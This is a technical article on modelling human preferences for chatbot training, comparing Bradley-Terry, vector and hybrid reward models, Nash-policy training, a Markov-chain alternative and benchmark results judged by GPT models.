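Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the correct answer from four. With Gemma-2B, a small language model, the best hybrid scored 57.6%, compared with 55.9% for Bradley-Terry and 56.4% for the best pure vector model. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the best hybrid scored 71.0%, and Bradley-Terry and the best pure vector model both scored 70.1%.

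These gains are small and probably don't come from modelling cycles. If one answer is correct and three are wrong, the benchmark contains no cycles. The hybrid also has more outputs, which may help on their own. On the mathematics questions, the best Llama hybrid scored 60.1%, below Bradley-Terry's 64.5%. Removing a limit on vector length that was supposed to help raised one version to 71.3%, higher than any complete hybrid, which suggests that differences of about a point could be chance.

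The hybrid separates ranking from cycles only if its vectors average to zero. In the model that Huang and colleagues checked, they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the vectors had probably captured some of the ranking too. The size of the vector part is therefore not a reliable measure of how cyclic raters' preferences are.

### What to write when no answer wins

A preference model predicts choices, but the developer still has to decide which answers the chatbot should give. When each answer has a score, the natural aim is the highest-scoring answer, but when preferences form a cycle, every answer in the cycle loses to another.

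*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proposes training a language model towards a *Nash policy*, a possibly random way of answering that no other way beats more than half the time. The method trains two copies of the model against each other, each to write answers that raters would prefer to the other's.

The raters in the earlier example choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60%, and C over A 70%. The Borda counts are 0.60 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.55 for C, so a Bradley-Terry model trained on equally sampled pairs ranks A first. If the three answers start out equally likely and the penalty weight is 0.1, the trained chatbot writes A about 80% of the time and C about 20%. But a chatbot that always wrote C would beat it in 66% of comparisons.

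To find the Nash policy, let $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ be the chances of writing each answer. Each answer should win exactly half of its comparisons against the policy. Against A, B falls 40 points short of an even split and C is 20 points above it, so these have to cancel. The same reasoning applies to B and C:

$$0.4\,p_B = 0.2\,p_C, \qquad 0.4\,p_A = 0.1\,p_C, \qquad 0.2\,p_A = 0.1\,p_B.$$

The solution is $p_A = 1/7$, $p_B = 2/7$ and $p_C = 4/7$. The Bradley-Terry favourite is now the least likely answer. (The three percentages in this cycle add up to 220%, above the limit of 200% for any mixture of consistent rankings, so at least some of these raters would need to have cyclic preferences themselves.)

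The best argument for the Nash policy is that no majority prefers another answer, or mixture of answers, to it. The policy depends only on the percentage for each pair, so showing raters the pair A and B eight times as often as the other pairs doesn't change it, provided that the preference model predicts every pair accurately. If one answer beats every other, the policy always writes that answer, so it would write the frank one in the example with the frank and mild answers.

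Liu and colleagues, who proved the theorem about majority cycles among small panels of raters, show that the Nash policy mixes answers exactly when no answer beats all the others. If there are no ties, the mix includes at least three answers. They see this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, because under their assumptions a single winner becomes rare as the number of answers, $n$, grows. With three raters, the probability of a single winner falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

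This protects minorities less than it seems to. The lack of a winner, like the cycles in their theorem, comes from sampling a small panel, so the mixture may reflect who happened to be on it. When a winner exists, the minority's preferred answer gets no weight. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang et al., 2025) gives the example of two almost tied answers. If 51% of raters prefer one, the Nash policy always produces it, and a two-point swing would make the policy always produce the other.

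Kim and colleagues also point out that the Nash policy fails *monotonicity*, the condition that an answer shouldn't become less likely because raters like it more. In the example above, if A's share against B rises from 90% to 95%, A's chance of being written falls from 14.3% to 13.3%. The larger loss to A makes B less useful to the policy, even though B beats C, so the policy writes C more often, and C beats A.

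One proposed method makes the frequency of each answer more nearly proportional to the share of raters who rank it first. Comparisons don't fully determine these shares, because populations with different shares can produce the same comparison results. The method therefore uses the range of shares consistent with the data.

### Random verdicts on moral questions

Randomness is harmless when raters disagree about style, but it is harder to defend when two users ask whether they may break a promise to a friend and one is told yes and the other no. Chatbots already vary their answers, but training toward a Nash policy would make such variation the goal. Raters might prefer an answer that explains both sides to either verdict. The policy would then always give that answer, but only if the training data include one.

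The Nash policy also reproduces framing effects and can exaggerate them. Suppose again that a rewording moves support from 55% to 45%, this time for an act that the user's prompt describes as either saving lives or killing. If the only possible answers are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the Nash policy always outputs "acceptable" under the first wording and never under the second. Dropping the assumption of a single score doesn't help here because the preferences within each prompt are already consistent.

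The method also cannot distinguish real cycles from sampling noise. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. With 11 independent judgments per pair, each majority has about a 25% chance of being wrong, and 19% of triples like this will look cyclic. A policy based on those raw percentages would sometimes write C, which loses to both A and B. A neural network that pools similar comparisons will make fewer such errors, but only if the cycles are noise.

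Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, call the Nash objective pessimistic because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent. Their alternative starts with one answer and repeatedly replaces it. The chance of moving to a new answer is proportional to how likely the original language model was to write it, multiplied by the odds that raters prefer it to the current one. In the example with 90%, 60% and 70% majorities, if the original model is equally likely to write each answer, the process eventually spends 36% of its time on A, 24% on B and 40% on C. This is a less extreme compromise than the Nash policy, but it still chooses answers at random.

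Koriyama and Liang also prove that all three approaches give nearly the same result when the cyclic part is small. The first step of their method, and of a similar procedure for finding the Nash policy, is approximately ordinary training on an average-preference reward. The second step makes most of the correction for cycles. How small the cyclic part must be depends on the penalty for departing from the original model. A cyclic part of 0.1 in log odds would on its own give majorities of only 52.5%, but with a penalty weight of 0.1 it has as much influence as a cyclic part of 1 would have with a penalty weight of 1.

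### Results from AI judges

The strongest practical case for a more flexible model would be that people prefer chatbots trained with it, but the published comparisons mostly use GPT models as judges. The table gives win rates for chatbots trained with the vector model from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and the hybrid from Huang and colleagues. A length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

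| Alternative model | Measure | Bradley-Terry | Alternative | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, 2B parameters | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 44.2% | 48.3% | GPT-4-turbo |
| Vector, 2B parameters | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 42.2% | 37.7% | GPT-4-turbo |
| Vector, 8B parameters | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 38.6% | 41.5% | GPT-4-turbo |
| Vector, 8B parameters | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 40.4% | 39.0% | GPT-4-turbo |
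| Hybrid, 2B parameters | Arena-Hard | 40.9% | 46.8% | GPT-4-turbo |
| Hybrid, training a 9B chatbot | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 48.8% | 52.2% | GPT-4o-mini |

The vector model's gains disappear after the length adjustment. Its chatbots wrote answers 20% longer than the Bradley-Terry chatbots' with the smaller preference model and 65% longer with the larger one, so length may explain the higher raw win rates.

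The hybrid's results are better, but the preference model may not be the only reason. Huang and colleagues trained the hybrid chatbots with a new procedure that adjusts the weight of each part, and the Bradley-Terry chatbots with an older one. According to the paper's formula, the new procedure doubles the weight of the score part in the first round and ignores the cyclic part. In the third and last round, the score part has a weight of 1.58 and the cyclic part 0.42. On AlpacaEval, this schedule beat a hybrid with both parts at full weight by 1.75 points. Because the best results came from training that relied mostly on ordinary scores, they provide little evidence that cycles matter.

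Huang and colleagues report that they checked the GPT judges against human judgments and found the judges reliable. But a judge can agree with people on most pairs without reproducing the cycles in their preferences. In a proper test, people would compare chatbots trained with and without the cyclic part, on prompts where earlier judgments had confirmed a cycle.

### Matching the model to the problem

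Developers should choose a model only after finding out what kind of inconsistency they have:

| What the developer has found | Suitable model | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips around a steady order | Bradley-Terry | Ordinary comparisons with balanced pairs |
| An advantage for the first answer | Bradley-Terry with an order term | The position of each answer |
| Different verdicts under different instructions or criteria | Bradley-Terry with the instructions or criterion in the input | A record of which applied to each judgment |
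| Conflicts with no recorded explanation | Distributional model | Several opponents for similar answers, and a dataset with one standard for comparison |
| A confirmed cycle among a fixed set of options | Transitive-cyclic decomposition | Many judgments of every pair |
| Confirmed cycles that the model must predict for new answers | Hybrid of scores and vectors | Prompts with three or more answers and repeated judgments of each pair |

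Recording the context is usually the best first step, because it takes little effort and may remove the apparent cycle. It also makes the developer choose openly which standard the chatbot should follow for which requests. For framing effects, adding the wording to the input isn't enough, because the developer still has to decide which verdict to train on.

If a more flexible model seems necessary, it should predict new judgments of the same triples better than Bradley-Terry does. An improvement on a general benchmark isn't enough, because the model's extra outputs may help for reasons unrelated to cycles.

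Plain Bradley-Terry is still the sensible choice when questions have a right answer, when raters' errors are mostly random, or when the cyclic part of the preferences is small compared with the penalty weight. It can also be reasonable when a cycle is real. If pairs are sampled equally, it ranks answers in Borda order, and a team may prefer one consistent answer to a moral question over a random mixture, even if a majority would choose something else.

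It is also the safer choice for the typical dataset with two answers per prompt and one judgment per pair. A hybrid could detect a cycle in such data only by pooling similar answers to different prompts, and the pooling can itself produce a cycle.
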